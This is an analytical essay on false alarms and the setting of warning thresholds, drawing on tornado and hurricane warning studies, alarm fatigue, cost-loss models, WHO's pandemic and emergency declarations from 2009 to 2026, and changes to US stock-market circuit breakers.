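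The figures that Lim and colleagues report rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a fall of more than about 6% in the odds of acting for each 10-point rise in the ratio. Trainor and colleagues estimated a fall of 18%, so a small sample alone doesn't explain why the survey didn't detect the effect. However, Trainor and colleagues asked about an event in the past few weeks, while participants in the later surveys might have been recalling a much older one.

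Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. People who take every warning seriously have more false alarms to remember, because they shelter each time, so this result doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to shelter. Those who rated tornado alerts as more accurate were also more likely to have acted, which suggests that the surveys partly measured how attentive people were.

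### An evacuation order repeated within two months

Evacuating a coast is far more disruptive than spending half an hour in a basement, so a false alarm might do more to discourage people from responding to the next warning. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes 271 interviews that Dow and her colleagues conducted in two South Carolina towns less than two weeks after Fran.

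Compliance rose from 42% for Hurricane Bertha to 60% for Hurricane Fran, and 76% of residents did the same thing both times. If these percentages describe the same people, about 21% stayed for Bertha but left for Fran, and only about 3% did the reverse. Most of those who said they would not evacuate for another hurricane hadn't left for either storm, and only a few of them mentioned the recent false alarms.

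But Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden a cry-wolf effect. Perhaps 70% would have left if there had been no false alarm for Bertha. Dow had no similar town to compare that had received only the second order, so we can't rule this out from the interviews. They do show that a false alarm doesn't necessarily stop most people from leaving when the next threat looks worse.

Officials still lost some credibility. Residents rated the Weather Channel as more reliable than the governor's office, and fewer than 2% of those who were undecided about leaving next time said their decision would depend on official orders. Residents had hours or days to assess the storm's track and strength for themselves, so they could distrust the order and still respond to the danger.

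### Why the studies disagree

People are poor judges of how often alarms are false. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, the average estimate of the false alarm ratio was 39%, less than half the true figure, and people's estimates did not correlate with the actual ratio in their county. Trainor and colleagues found that 65% of people rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the ratio in most areas was above 50%. A change in the official ratio may have little effect because few people notice it.

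Other studies measure how accurate people think warnings are. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Perceptions of accuracy partly reflected the real record of warnings and tornadoes, but also people's knowledge and demographic characteristics. The survey makes it plausible that errors reduce compliance by reducing trust, but it can't show by how much, because people were responding to a hypothetical warning.

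What people say they would do is weak evidence, because it is easy to give either answer in a survey. When Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings. Records of cars leaving a town or counts of people arriving at shelters would be better evidence.

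The reason for a false alarm may also matter more than how many there have been. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London, reports that people who understand why an alarm was false usually respond just as well to the next one. This is not true of repeated false alarms, though an explanation can make people more willing to accept those too. Trainor and colleagues found that 41% of people described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, while 35% described it as a warning without good cause. Some in the second group thought forecasters had lied to them. A county where most people hold the first view can probably tolerate more false alarms than one where most hold the second.

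The dam siren in Carnation, Washington, has gone off by mistake eight times. Each time, the town's mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else had come. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. This is only an anecdote, and some people may have stayed because they had already heard the alarm was a mistake. But waiting would be dangerous if the dam failed, because people would have at most an hour to get out.

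The cost of responding should also matter. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. At that rate, half an hour under a warning costs a person about $6. An evacuation can cost a family hundreds of dollars, yet the hurricane interviews showed less of a cry-wolf effect than some of the tornado studies did. Perhaps being able to check the danger independently matters more than the cost, since someone under a tornado warning has only minutes to decide and may have nothing else to go on.

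The evidence suggests that false alarms do reduce the public's response, but usually by a small amount. The two experiments are the best evidence on whether the effect exists, because they controlled the history of alarms, but they are weaker evidence of its size in a real emergency. An agency that needs to know the size should record how many people respond to each of its own alarms, then compare responses to equally strong alarms after a hit and after a false alarm. It should start before anyone suspects a problem so that it has a baseline.

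### Pilots, controllers and nurses

An operator may face dozens of alarms in a shift, while a coastal family may face an evacuation order once in several years, so false alarms have far more opportunity to change the operator's behaviour. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a tracking task similar to flying while a cockpit display alerted them to other aircraft on a possible collision course. The pilots complied with the alerts less as the alerts became more prone to false alarms.

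They also got better at the tracking task, apparently because they had moved their attention from the alerts to flying. That is reasonable if most alerts are false, but it becomes dangerous when a true alert sounds the same as the others.

Measuring whether false alarms make people stop responding in real work requires separating true alerts from false ones, because an air traffic controller who ignores a false alert has made no mistake. Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system*, therefore used radar tracks to classify 497 alerts at five facilities. They defined a cry-wolf effect as a controller failing to respond to a true alert, or responding late, because of a high rate of false ones. Few studies of the public measure the effect this precisely.

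Hospital staff call this problem alarm fatigue. Nautilus reports that repeated false alarms in intensive care units can cause it in nurses, raising the risk of accidents and deaths. A nurse who answers a false alarm leaves another patient unattended, so some delay in responding may be sensible prioritizing. Some of the fatigue comes from the number of alarms, including true ones that need no action. Raising a threshold can help with both problems, but so can sending each alarm only to the nurse responsible for that patient.

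### Officials who fear the effect

Officials can become reluctant to fire a trigger even if the public would respond as well as ever. They may want to avoid blame for another false alarm, or believe that the public has stopped listening. *Crying Wolf*, from the Australian research centre Bushfire CRC, describes warning fatigue as an idea that people take for granted. It notes that in 2010 the US National Weather Service said it was trying to reduce false alarms because it expected them to make communities complacent.

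That was a year before the tornado disasters after which forecasters raised their threshold. The higher threshold is the best evidence of reluctance among officials, although it followed many deaths and official reviews as well as false alarms. Health officials also faced criticism after the 2009 influenza pandemic.

Raising a warning threshold to prevent a cry-wolf effect can do more damage than the effect itself. After forecasters raised their threshold, they gave advance warning of fewer tornadoes, which left people without a warning to respond to in more cases. A manager who wants to reduce false alarms to protect public trust should therefore have some evidence that trust is affecting behaviour.

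### Putting credibility into the threshold

In the running cost-loss example, a response costs 1 and prevents half of a loss of 50, so the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 50), or 4%. If false alarms have made half the public stop responding, the response prevents only a quarter of the loss, and the threshold doubles to 1/(0.25 × 50), or 8%.

This is correct only if the cost stays the same, as it does when a council pays for buses and shelters however few people come. If people mainly lose their own time, those who ignore the alarm lose none, so the total time lost and the benefit both fall by half and the threshold stays at 4%.

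*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) models the second case. Let *q* be the share of people who comply, and assume for simplicity that a response prevents the whole loss. A warning then has an expected cost of *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*, compared with *pL* for no warning. The warning has the lower expected cost when *qC* < *qpL*. Dividing by *q* leaves the ordinary rule, *p* > *C*/*L*. Low compliance makes warnings less valuable, but if compliance is fixed, that is no reason to issue fewer of them.

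The best threshold changes when compliance depends on it, because a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms and so more people respond to the warnings that remain. Roulston and Smith first assumed that the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so that a threshold of 30% gets 30% compliance, and that all forecast probabilities are equally common. If responding costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is then about 58%. This is close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify a threshold that high.

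They then vary how tolerant people are of false alarms by setting compliance equal to the threshold raised to a power λ. If λ is zero, everyone always complies. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the correction is most valuable when λ is about 0.2 and strong forecasts are common. In that case, raising the threshold from 1% to 30% increases compliance from 40% to 79% and cuts the average total cost by more than half.

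In other conditions the correction hardly matters. It saves less than 5% when people are very intolerant of false alarms and strong forecasts are rare, because such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give. It also saves little when responding costs half as much as the loss, because the ordinary threshold is already high. Roulston and Smith chose their compliance curves for illustration and acknowledge that the real relationship is poorly understood.

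The effect measured in the Osnabrück experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues allows a rough estimate. The next table uses the invented trigger from earlier, which monitors 100,000 periods containing 100 events, and the costs from the running example. It assumes that people who ignore an alarm pay nothing. The second row treats the fall in offers as a fall in compliance and extends it in a straight line, from 100% compliance when no alarms are false to 78% when all are. The table gives the false alarms and misses at the best threshold.

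| How false alarms affect compliance | Best threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if the threshold stays at 4% | Total cost at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 4% | 172 | 15 | 3,130 | 3,130 |
| As in the Osnabrück experiment | 8% | 90 | 20 | 3,400 | 3,380 |
| Compliance equals the share of alarms that are true | 43% | 13 | 37 | 4,380 | 3,770 |

Accounting for the measured cry-wolf effect doubles the best threshold and cuts false alarms by almost half, but it lowers the total cost by less than 1%. With the much stronger effect in the last row, the same correction lowers the total cost by 14%, though it more than doubles the number of misses.

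The last row is conceivable. Lim and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. Operators, who see the results of hundreds of alarms, might come close to this. The public probably wouldn't, because people who think 39% of warnings are false will comply far more often than people who know the figure is 87%.

The model also leaves out the trust that people lose after a miss. Including that loss would favour a lower threshold and might cancel a small upward correction. For warnings to the public, it therefore seems best to start from the ordinary threshold and raise it to protect credibility only if the agency's own records show that compliance is falling. The case for raising it in advance is stronger for operators.

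### Giving the probability with the alarm

Roulston and Smith recommended that forecasters stop guessing how well people tolerate false alarms. A forecaster who says only "take shelter", without giving a probability, is assuming something about everyone's tolerance as well as their costs.

LeClerc and Joslyn found that stating the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. In the Osnabrück experiment, the stated probability affected offers much more than the history of false alarms did, and participants who had received too many warnings still offered more when the probability was higher. But those who had received too few warnings offered a lot after a warning whether the probability was high or low, as though they no longer believed the number.

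Forecasters can give advice along with a probability. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, note that in earlier studies people made better decisions with numerical risks than with best-guess forecasts alone, but still not the best possible ones. Advice may help people who find the numbers hard to use. A precommitted trigger also needs a fixed threshold for any response that people must make together, such as closing schools. A health agency can announce that it acts at a 30% chance, so that people expect most of its alarms near that threshold to be false.

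## After an alarm judged needless: the 2009 influenza pandemic and later declarations

On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the first influenza pandemic in 41 years. The virus had spread far enough to meet WHO's rule for declaring a pandemic, but most people who caught it recovered without treatment, and within months European politicians were calling the pandemic a fake. WHO has since taken months to declare an emergency over some much deadlier outbreaks. A common explanation is that the criticism left its officials afraid of another false alarm.

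### Two triggers

WHO had two triggers in 2009. The newer one was the "public health emergency of international concern", created by the International Health Regulations, an agreement that binds 194 countries and took effect in 2007. WHO's director-general can declare such an emergency when an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries by spreading, and may need a coordinated international response. The Regulations set no numerical thresholds for these conditions. A committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who makes the decision and can then recommend nonbinding measures to countries.

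The older trigger was a six-phase scale in WHO's influenza guidance. In the version published in April 2009, phase 5 meant that a new virus was causing sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions. Phase 6, a pandemic, meant that it was also causing them in a second region, whether or not it had killed anyone.

Countries are supposed to report unusual outbreaks well before either trigger fires, and this first stage is sensitive. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the report of a review committee chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, describes a test in which officials from 142 countries said which of ten invented outbreaks they would report. A median of 82% of countries agreed with a panel of experts on the outbreaks the panel would have reported, but only 51% agreed on those it would not have reported, so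 almost half would have sent a needless report. The second stage, declaring an emergency, was much stricter. By 2011 WHO had heard of several hundred events under the new Regulations and had declared one emergency.

### From the first alert to phase 6

On 23 April 2009, laboratories in Canada and the United States confirmed that sick people in Mexico and two children in California had the same new virus. WHO declared an emergency two days later and then raised its pandemic alert phase in steps.

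| Date in 2009 | What countries had reported | WHO's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Nearly 1,000 cases in Mexico, mostly unconfirmed, with 59 deaths; a few cases in the United States | International emergency; phase stays at 3 |
| 27 April | Confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and Britain too | Phase 4 |
| 29 April | 148 confirmed cases in nine countries | Phase 5 |
| 11 June | More than 26,000 confirmed cases in over 70 countries | Phase 6 |

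The last step, to phase 6, took six weeks. John Mackenzie, who chaired the emergency committee, told Fineberg's reviewers that several countries had made "quite an impassioned plea" in May for WHO to wait until it had good evidence of sustained spread elsewhere. The reviewers wrote to the committee's members and adviser, and nine replied. Some of them thought WHO had declared phase 6 too late, and none thought it had acted too early.

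WHO had once checked 119 national pandemic plans and found that 68% followed its phases, so declaring phase 6 could set off measures in countries without a single case. Some governments had also signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. The first doses were ready in late September. By the time supplies were plentiful, tests had shown that most people needed one dose instead of two, and in some countries the public had lost interest. France had ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population.

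By August 2010, when WHO declared the pandemic over, countries had reported about 18,400 laboratory-confirmed deaths. Most people who die of influenza are never tested for it, so this count was bound to be too low. In 2012 a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year (range 151,700 to 575,400). That is roughly as many as seasonal influenza kills in a year, but the victims were much younger. In the United States, 87% of them were under 65, and working-age adults were 12 times as likely to die as in a typical season.

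Whether the 2009 pandemic declaration was a false alarm depends on what the trigger was meant to signal. The virus did spread worldwide, but it did not cause the catastrophe that many governments and newspapers thought the declaration signalled.

A trigger that took severity into account would have had to rely on early figures, which were very misleading. On 24 April, Mexico's count implied that about 6% of patients were dying. By 11 June, with 144 deaths among 28,774 confirmed cases worldwide, the figure was 0.5%, and the true rate was far lower. Doctors notice the sickest patients first, so a new disease nearly always looks deadlier at the start. A trigger set at a 2% death rate would have fired in April but not in June.

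Governments had to order vaccine before they knew which figure was right. By the cost-loss rule, even a modest chance of a severe pandemic could justify an order, and the early outbreaks led many experts to expect a worse pandemic than the one that came. The mild outcome therefore doesn't show that the orders were a mistake. It is easier to fault contracts that didn't let governments cancel as the evidence improved.

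### The accusations

In June 2010 a parliamentary committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights body that then had 47 member countries, published the results of an inquiry led by the British MP Paul Flynn. The committee accused health authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. It also suspected that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic to make the declaration possible, and objected that WHO was keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret.

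The same week, *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reported in the medical journal BMJ that scientists who had helped WHO plan for a pandemic had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it. CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* identifies the scientists as Fred Hayden, Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson. Hayden wrote the section on antiviral drugs in WHO's 2004 guidance. According to the BMJ's editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010), he was receiving consulting and lecture fees at the time from Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu.

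The experts had not necessarily hidden anything. Nicholson, for example, had declared earlier funding from Roche and its competitor GSK in a 2003 paper, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *WHO swine flu advisors had links to drug companies* (2010). The complaint was that WHO had never published these interests alongside its guidance. This is good evidence that WHO handled conflicts of interest badly when it advised governments to stockpile antivirals, but weak evidence about the decision to declare phase 6, which a different group considered five years later. Outsiders could not, however, check that group's interests while its membership was secret.

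WHO denied that commercial interests had influenced its decisions, as Medical Xpress (2010) reported. It also said that it had safeguards against conflicts of interest and that the virus had met clearly defined criteria.

### The missing words on the web page

For six years, the top of WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness had said that an influenza pandemic brings "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, five weeks before it declared phase 6, WHO removed those words without notice or explanation. Doshi (2011), in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, writes that WHO did so after a question from a CNN reporter, but WHO told Fineberg's reviewers that its web manager had found the problem during a routine check. The page had described the kind of pandemic that people expected from H5N1, a bird flu that kills about 60% of people with confirmed infections.

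WHO insisted that the phrase was a description and had never been part of its definition. Doshi replied that WHO had no definition. Its guidance of 1999, 2005 and 2009 defined phases but not pandemic influenza itself. The web page therefore did not affect the decision to declare phase 6, though it showed what WHO expected a pandemic to be like.

Doshi also points to a change that did affect whether the 2009 virus counted as a pandemic virus. The 2005 guidance required a new subtype, which would have excluded the 2009 virus because it belonged to H1N1, a subtype already in circulation. The 2009 guidance required only a new mixture of genes from existing viruses. WHO published it on 25 April, the day it declared the emergency. Fineberg's reviewers concluded that the revision had been under way for years, which seems right, since nobody could have rewritten and cleared such a document in the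 few days after the virus appeared. The timing still gave critics reason to be suspicious.

Going back to the older wording on severity would probably have made no difference. The 1999 guidance called for signs that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population, and evidence from Mexico would very likely have met that requirement. A study of 899 hospital patients there found that 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died, many of them young.

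Doshi argues more broadly that the word "pandemic" must imply severity, because otherwise there is no reason to plan for pandemics separately from ordinary influenza. Planners had prepared for something like 1918 and paid little attention to the much milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Even their "best case" forecasts had 4 to 30 times as many deaths as seasonal influenza. Kelly (2011), in *The classical definition of a pandemic is not elusive*, replied that epidemiologists have long used the word for an epidemic that crosses borders over a very wide area, whether or not it is severe. Nicoll (2011), in *Planning for uncertainty*, accepted that definition but thought a proportionate response should depend on a detailed description of the disease.

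Nicoll's position seems the most useful for designing a trigger. WHO's problem was more that the single word "pandemic" started so many responses at once than how WHO defined it. Closer surveillance could sensibly start as soon as a new virus spread, but buying vaccine for a whole country needed a separate trigger that also depended on severity.

### What the Fineberg committee found

Fineberg's committee had access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed its staff, advisers and drug companies. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. Five members of the emergency committee and the committee's adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, and WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone.

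The committee was not fully independent, since WHO's director-general had proposed the review. According to IP-Watch (2010), the BMJ's journalists reported concerns that 13 of the 29 reviewers were already WHO experts under the same Regulations. A search of files and interviews might also miss a private motive. The timing is more persuasive than the committee's review, because an organisation that wanted to trigger vaccine contracts would not have resisted phase 6 for six weeks while its own rule was close to being met, or perhaps already met.

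The reviewers did, however, call the phases needlessly complex, because there were more phases than different things to do, and suggested having only three. They said WHO had lacked a consistent and understandable way of describing severity. It had used "mild" and "moderate" for both individual patients and the whole pandemic without defining either word. They also thought WHO should have named the committee's members from the start. Mackenzie disagreed, arguing that drug companies, test makers and governments would have put the members under enormous pressure.

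WHO made matters worse by responding slowly. Critics had claimed since July 2009 that WHO was helping the drug industry, but it did not formally respond until December, when it posted a note on its website. It had also stopped its regular press conferences soon after declaring phase 6, when people had most reason to ask what the declaration meant.

### How WHO changed the triggers

In 2013 WHO published new influenza guidance with four phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. More importantly, the phases now only described the global situation. Each country was to assess its own risk and choose its own measures, so a WHO declaration would no longer start the same plan everywhere. This removes most of the harm from a global false alarm, but it also makes it easier for a hesitant government to justify doing nothing.

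WHO developed a separate measure of severity. *Establishing thresholds and parameters for pandemic influenza severity assessment, Australia* lists its three indicators: how easily the virus spreads, how seriously ill it makes people, and how much it strains society and health services. Countries work out thresholds for each indicator, which lets them compare seasons. Canada helped test the method from 2014 to 2016, and WHO published official guidance in 2017, according to *Establishing Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA) parameters and thresholds for Canada’s FluWatch*.

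Countries are supposed to use the measure every week during ordinary influenza seasons. This gives them a baseline and some practice, both of which many lacked in 2009. But a new virus may well appear first in a country that has neither, and even a good baseline can't correct an early count that includes only the sickest patients.

Another proposal was an intermediate alert. The emergency declaration is all or nothing, so a committee that is worried but unsure has to advise against it. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, two review panels recommended a lower level of alarm, and in January 2020 the emergency committee on the new coronavirus asked WHO to consider one. An intermediate alert would let WHO call for money and preparation without claiming that the whole world was in danger. However, a nervous committee might settle for it instead of recommending a full declaration, and some countries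 might impose travel bans as soon as WHO used it.

In June 2024 governments amended the Regulations to add a level above the international emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". The change took effect in September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected it. To qualify, an infectious disease must already be an international emergency. It must also have spread widely in several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Finally, it must require a faster and broader international response.

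Unlike the old phase 6, this definition includes harm. In late April 2009, when Mexico was reporting one death for every 17 cases, someone could reasonably have argued that the risk was high. By June, hospitals in most countries were coping, and the pandemic would probably not have qualified. Including "high risk" in the definition lets the trigger fire early enough to be useful, but the trigger still depends on a forecast.

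### Did 2009 make WHO slow?

The table shows how long WHO took to declare later emergencies, counted from the first official report or confirmation of each outbreak. For mpox in 2024, the count starts when the new strain reached neighbouring countries.

| Emergency | Start | Declaration | Time taken | Reported cases at declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 23 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 2 days | About 1,000, mostly unconfirmed |
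| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | About 1,700 |
| Ebola, DR Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days | About 2,500 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | About 7,800 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days | Over 16,000 |
| Mpox, new strain | Late July 2024 | 14 August 2024 | About 3 weeks | Over 15,000 in DR Congo that year |
| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |

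WHO mostly took longer to declare later emergencies than it did in 2009. But 2009 was the first emergency under the Regulations, so there is no earlier record to compare. The longest delay came ten years later, over Ebola, which kills about half the people it infects. If fear of another false alarm were the main reason for the delays, the longest should have come soon after 2009, and over a disease that might turn out to be mild.

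WHO also acted quickly in some cases that the table leaves out. It declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, when fewer than 100 cases had been reported that year. In February 2016 it declared another over birth defects, when scientists only suspected that the Zika virus was causing them.

The reviewers had already noticed in 2011 that WHO seemed to have set a high threshold for declaring emergencies. They thought it could have declared them over Nipah virus in Bangladesh in 2009, and over cholera in Haiti and polio in central Asia in 2010. They explained the high threshold by the large amount of staff and money that declarations took. WHO had spent more than $75 million on its immediate response to the influenza pandemic, not counting drugs and vaccines. The 2009 response may therefore have discouraged later declarations simply by showing how expensive they were.

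### Two Ebola epidemics

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is the strongest evidence for the claim. Margaret Chan, who had declared the 2009 pandemic, was still WHO's director-general. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June 2014 that the epidemic was out of control, but WHO did not convene an emergency committee until August.

The reasons on record are mostly political and economic. In June 2014, WHO officials worried that an emergency declaration might anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca, according to internal documents the Associated Press published in 2015. Poor data and past experience also played a part. No earlier Ebola outbreak had exceeded 425 cases, so it was natural to expect this one to fade too. WHO had also cut its outbreak budget by about half. Officials who had lived through 2009 may still have found these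 arguments easier to accept, but that is a guess.

The delay over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was longer but less harmful, because WHO didn't wait for a declaration to respond, and vaccination began within about a week. The emergency committee advised against a declaration in October 2018, in April 2019 and again in June, after the virus had reached Uganda. Its acting chair in June, Preben Aavitsland, had been one of Fineberg's reviewers. He said the committee saw little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might close their borders and stop trade. The committee changed its advice in July, after a case in Goma, a large city on the border with Rwanda.

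That fear had some basis in 2009. WHO had advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but several countries banned Mexican pork and some cancelled flights. Of 56 countries that answered a later survey, two had refused entry to people from affected countries and half had advised their citizens not to travel there. The Regulations require countries that seriously disrupt travel or trade to give WHO their reasons unprompted, but none did. So 2009 probably did contribute to later caution, mainly because an alarm harms the country that reports an outbreak, and only slightly because critics had called the pandemic a fake.

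Under the cost-loss rule, a declaration that brings border closures and little extra help should have a high threshold, because it does a lot of harm and prevents little. This holds even if nobody fears embarrassment. Raising more money for affected countries or discouraging trade bans would lower the threshold. But the committee's reasoning has a weakness. Although the Regulations require the director-general to consider the risk of interference with international traffic, withholding an alarm because others may overreact makes the alarm less informative about the disease.

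### COVID-19 and mpox

The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split roughly in half over whether to declare an emergency. Those against said there were few cases outside China and that they needed more information. Chinese officials had confirmed only on 20 January that the virus was passing between people. WHO declared an emergency a week after the meeting, once the virus was spreading from person to person in other countries. By then the number of confirmed cases had risen about thirteenfold.

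The committee's chair, Didier Houssin, was France's director-general for health in 2009, when France bought far more vaccine than it used. That experience could plausibly have contributed to the delay, but half the committee wanted to declare an emergency immediately, and the committee's stated reasons are enough to explain the delay. Some critics instead blame pressure from China. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020.

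An earlier declaration might not have achieved much, because a trigger's speed matters less when nobody has committed to a response. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) describes the declaration as the highest alarm available under international law at the time, yet most governments did little for weeks after it. Many acted only in March, around the time WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word that by then had no legal effect under the Regulations.

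Mpox in 2022 looks like a better test, because the disease was mild for most patients and WHO risked repeating 2009. The committee advised against a declaration in June, and in July nine members opposed one and six favoured it. The opponents pointed to the small number of deaths, the concentration of cases among men who have sex with men, and the danger of stigma. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, overruled the majority and declared an emergency when countries where the disease was not usually found had reported almost no deaths. His decision suggests that WHO was not governed by fear of false alarms.

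In 2024, the committee agreed unanimously at its first meeting that the new mpox strain was an emergency, a day after Africa's disease-control agency had declared one. The strain had been circulating in eastern Congo since about September 2023. Counted from then, the delay was 11 months, but for much of that time few patients could get a test, and nobody knew how far the strain had spread.

### Ebola in May 2026

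The most recent case in the table shows that WHO can still act within days. According to WHO Africa (2026), an investigation followed reports that four health workers had died within four days, and on 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Bundibugyo virus, which causes Ebola disease. Uganda confirmed two imported cases that day and the next.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced the emergency on 17 May, before the emergency committee had met. The International Health Regulations allow this when the affected countries agree, and the committee then advises on what to recommend. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gave the resulting recommendations on 22 May.

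WHO gave its reasons publicly. The virus had no approved vaccine or treatment, it had already crossed a border, and eight of the first 13 samples were positive. At that rate, about 150 of the 246 suspected cases would have been real, though the samples were not chosen at random. WHO also considered declaring a pandemic emergency, the new top level, but decided that the outbreak did not meet the criteria. As in 2009, it told other countries not to close their borders or restrict trade.

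WHO initially reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, then corrected its statement when a second test was negative. The correction did not affect the grounds for declaring an emergency. An editor's note gave both the old and new wording, which WHO had failed to do when it changed its web page in 2009.

Counting from the laboratory result makes the response look faster than it was. By the time WHO declared the emergency, Congo had 80 suspected deaths across at least three health zones. WHO could hardly have declared it much sooner after the test. The delay came before the test, when people were dying and nobody had yet identified the virus.

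## Revising a threshold on its record: stock-market circuit breakers

WHO rewrote its influenza trigger after one disputed alarm. US stock exchanges have been adjusting their circuit breakers for almost forty years, and the effect of each change is easier to see because the thresholds are numbers.

A market-wide circuit breaker stops all trading in shares when a broad index falls a set amount from the previous day's close. US exchanges adopted it after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6%. The halt is meant to give traders time to learn what is happening and find buyers before prices fall further.

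A circuit breaker trips only when the market falls, so a false alarm is an unnecessary halt. A miss is a disorderly collapse that no halt interrupts. Nobody can observe how the market would have behaved without the halt, which leaves plenty of room for opinion whenever someone revises the threshold.

### Thresholds that shrank

The table lists the main versions of the US rule, as described in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order in which the US securities regulator, the SEC, made the current version permanent.

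| Adopted | Fall that stops trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 Dow points | One or two hours (30 or 60 minutes from 1996) |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 Dow points | 30 or 60 minutes |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% of the Dow, converted into points each quarter | From 30 minutes to the rest of the day, depending on the size and time of the fall |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% of the S&P 500, recalculated daily | 15 minutes for the first two levels, the rest of the day for the third |

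In 1988 a fall of 250 points was 12% of the Dow, and 400 points was 19%. Share prices then rose, and by July 1996 the same falls were only about 4.5% and 7%. The trigger had become far more sensitive, though nobody had decided to make it so. That month the SEC approved shorter halts, which made each alarm less disruptive, but the exchanges did not change the thresholds.

The thresholds rose to 350 and 550 points early in 1997. With the Dow at about 6,800, these were falls of roughly 5% and 8%. Restoring the original 12% and 19% would have required thresholds of about 820 and 1,290 points. The SEC recognised that the problem would return and said it would work with the markets on a procedure for re-evaluating the thresholds at least once a year.

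Circuit breakers first halted trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow fell 350 points, which by then was only 4.54%. Trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, prices fell again and soon reached the second threshold, a fall of 7.18%, which ended trading for the day. The next day the Dow regained more than half of its loss. The industry concluded that falls of this size didn't justify stopping the market, and in 1998 the SEC approved thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

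The 1997 halt is hard to defend, since the 1988 rule would never have stopped trading for a 4.5% fall when it was new. The mistake was to set the threshold in points, because a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as the index rises. Inflation similarly erodes the real value of a threshold set in dollars. If a trigger is supposed to respond to a percentage, it is safer to write the percentage into the rule than to rely on someone to update the number.

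The 1998 version only partly did this. At the start of each quarter, the exchanges converted the percentages into points, using the Dow's average close in the previous month. This made the trigger less sensitive in a crash. For the last quarter of 2008 the 10% threshold was 1,100 points, but by late November the Dow had fallen so far that 1,100 points was almost 15% of it. The exchanges fixed this in 2012 by recalculating the thresholds every day.

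### The fall that tripped nothing

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the US market fell 9% and rebounded within minutes. Some trades in individual shares went through at absurd prices, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of them. The circuit breaker did not fire because the fall was short of the 10% threshold.

The cutoff time was also a problem. Under the 1998 rules, a 10% fall at or after 2:30 p.m. did not stop trading. The sharpest part of the crash came after that time, so the Dow could have fallen 11% without a halt. The 2012 revision therefore changed both settings. It lowered the first threshold to 7% and let the first two levels trigger a halt at any time before 3:25 p.m. It also replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500.

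A market-wide halt may not have been the best remedy, however, because the worst prices were in particular shares. In 2012 the SEC also approved a separate mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down, which keeps each share within a price band and can pause trading in it. With that in place, the Flash Crash was a weaker reason to lower the market-wide threshold as well.

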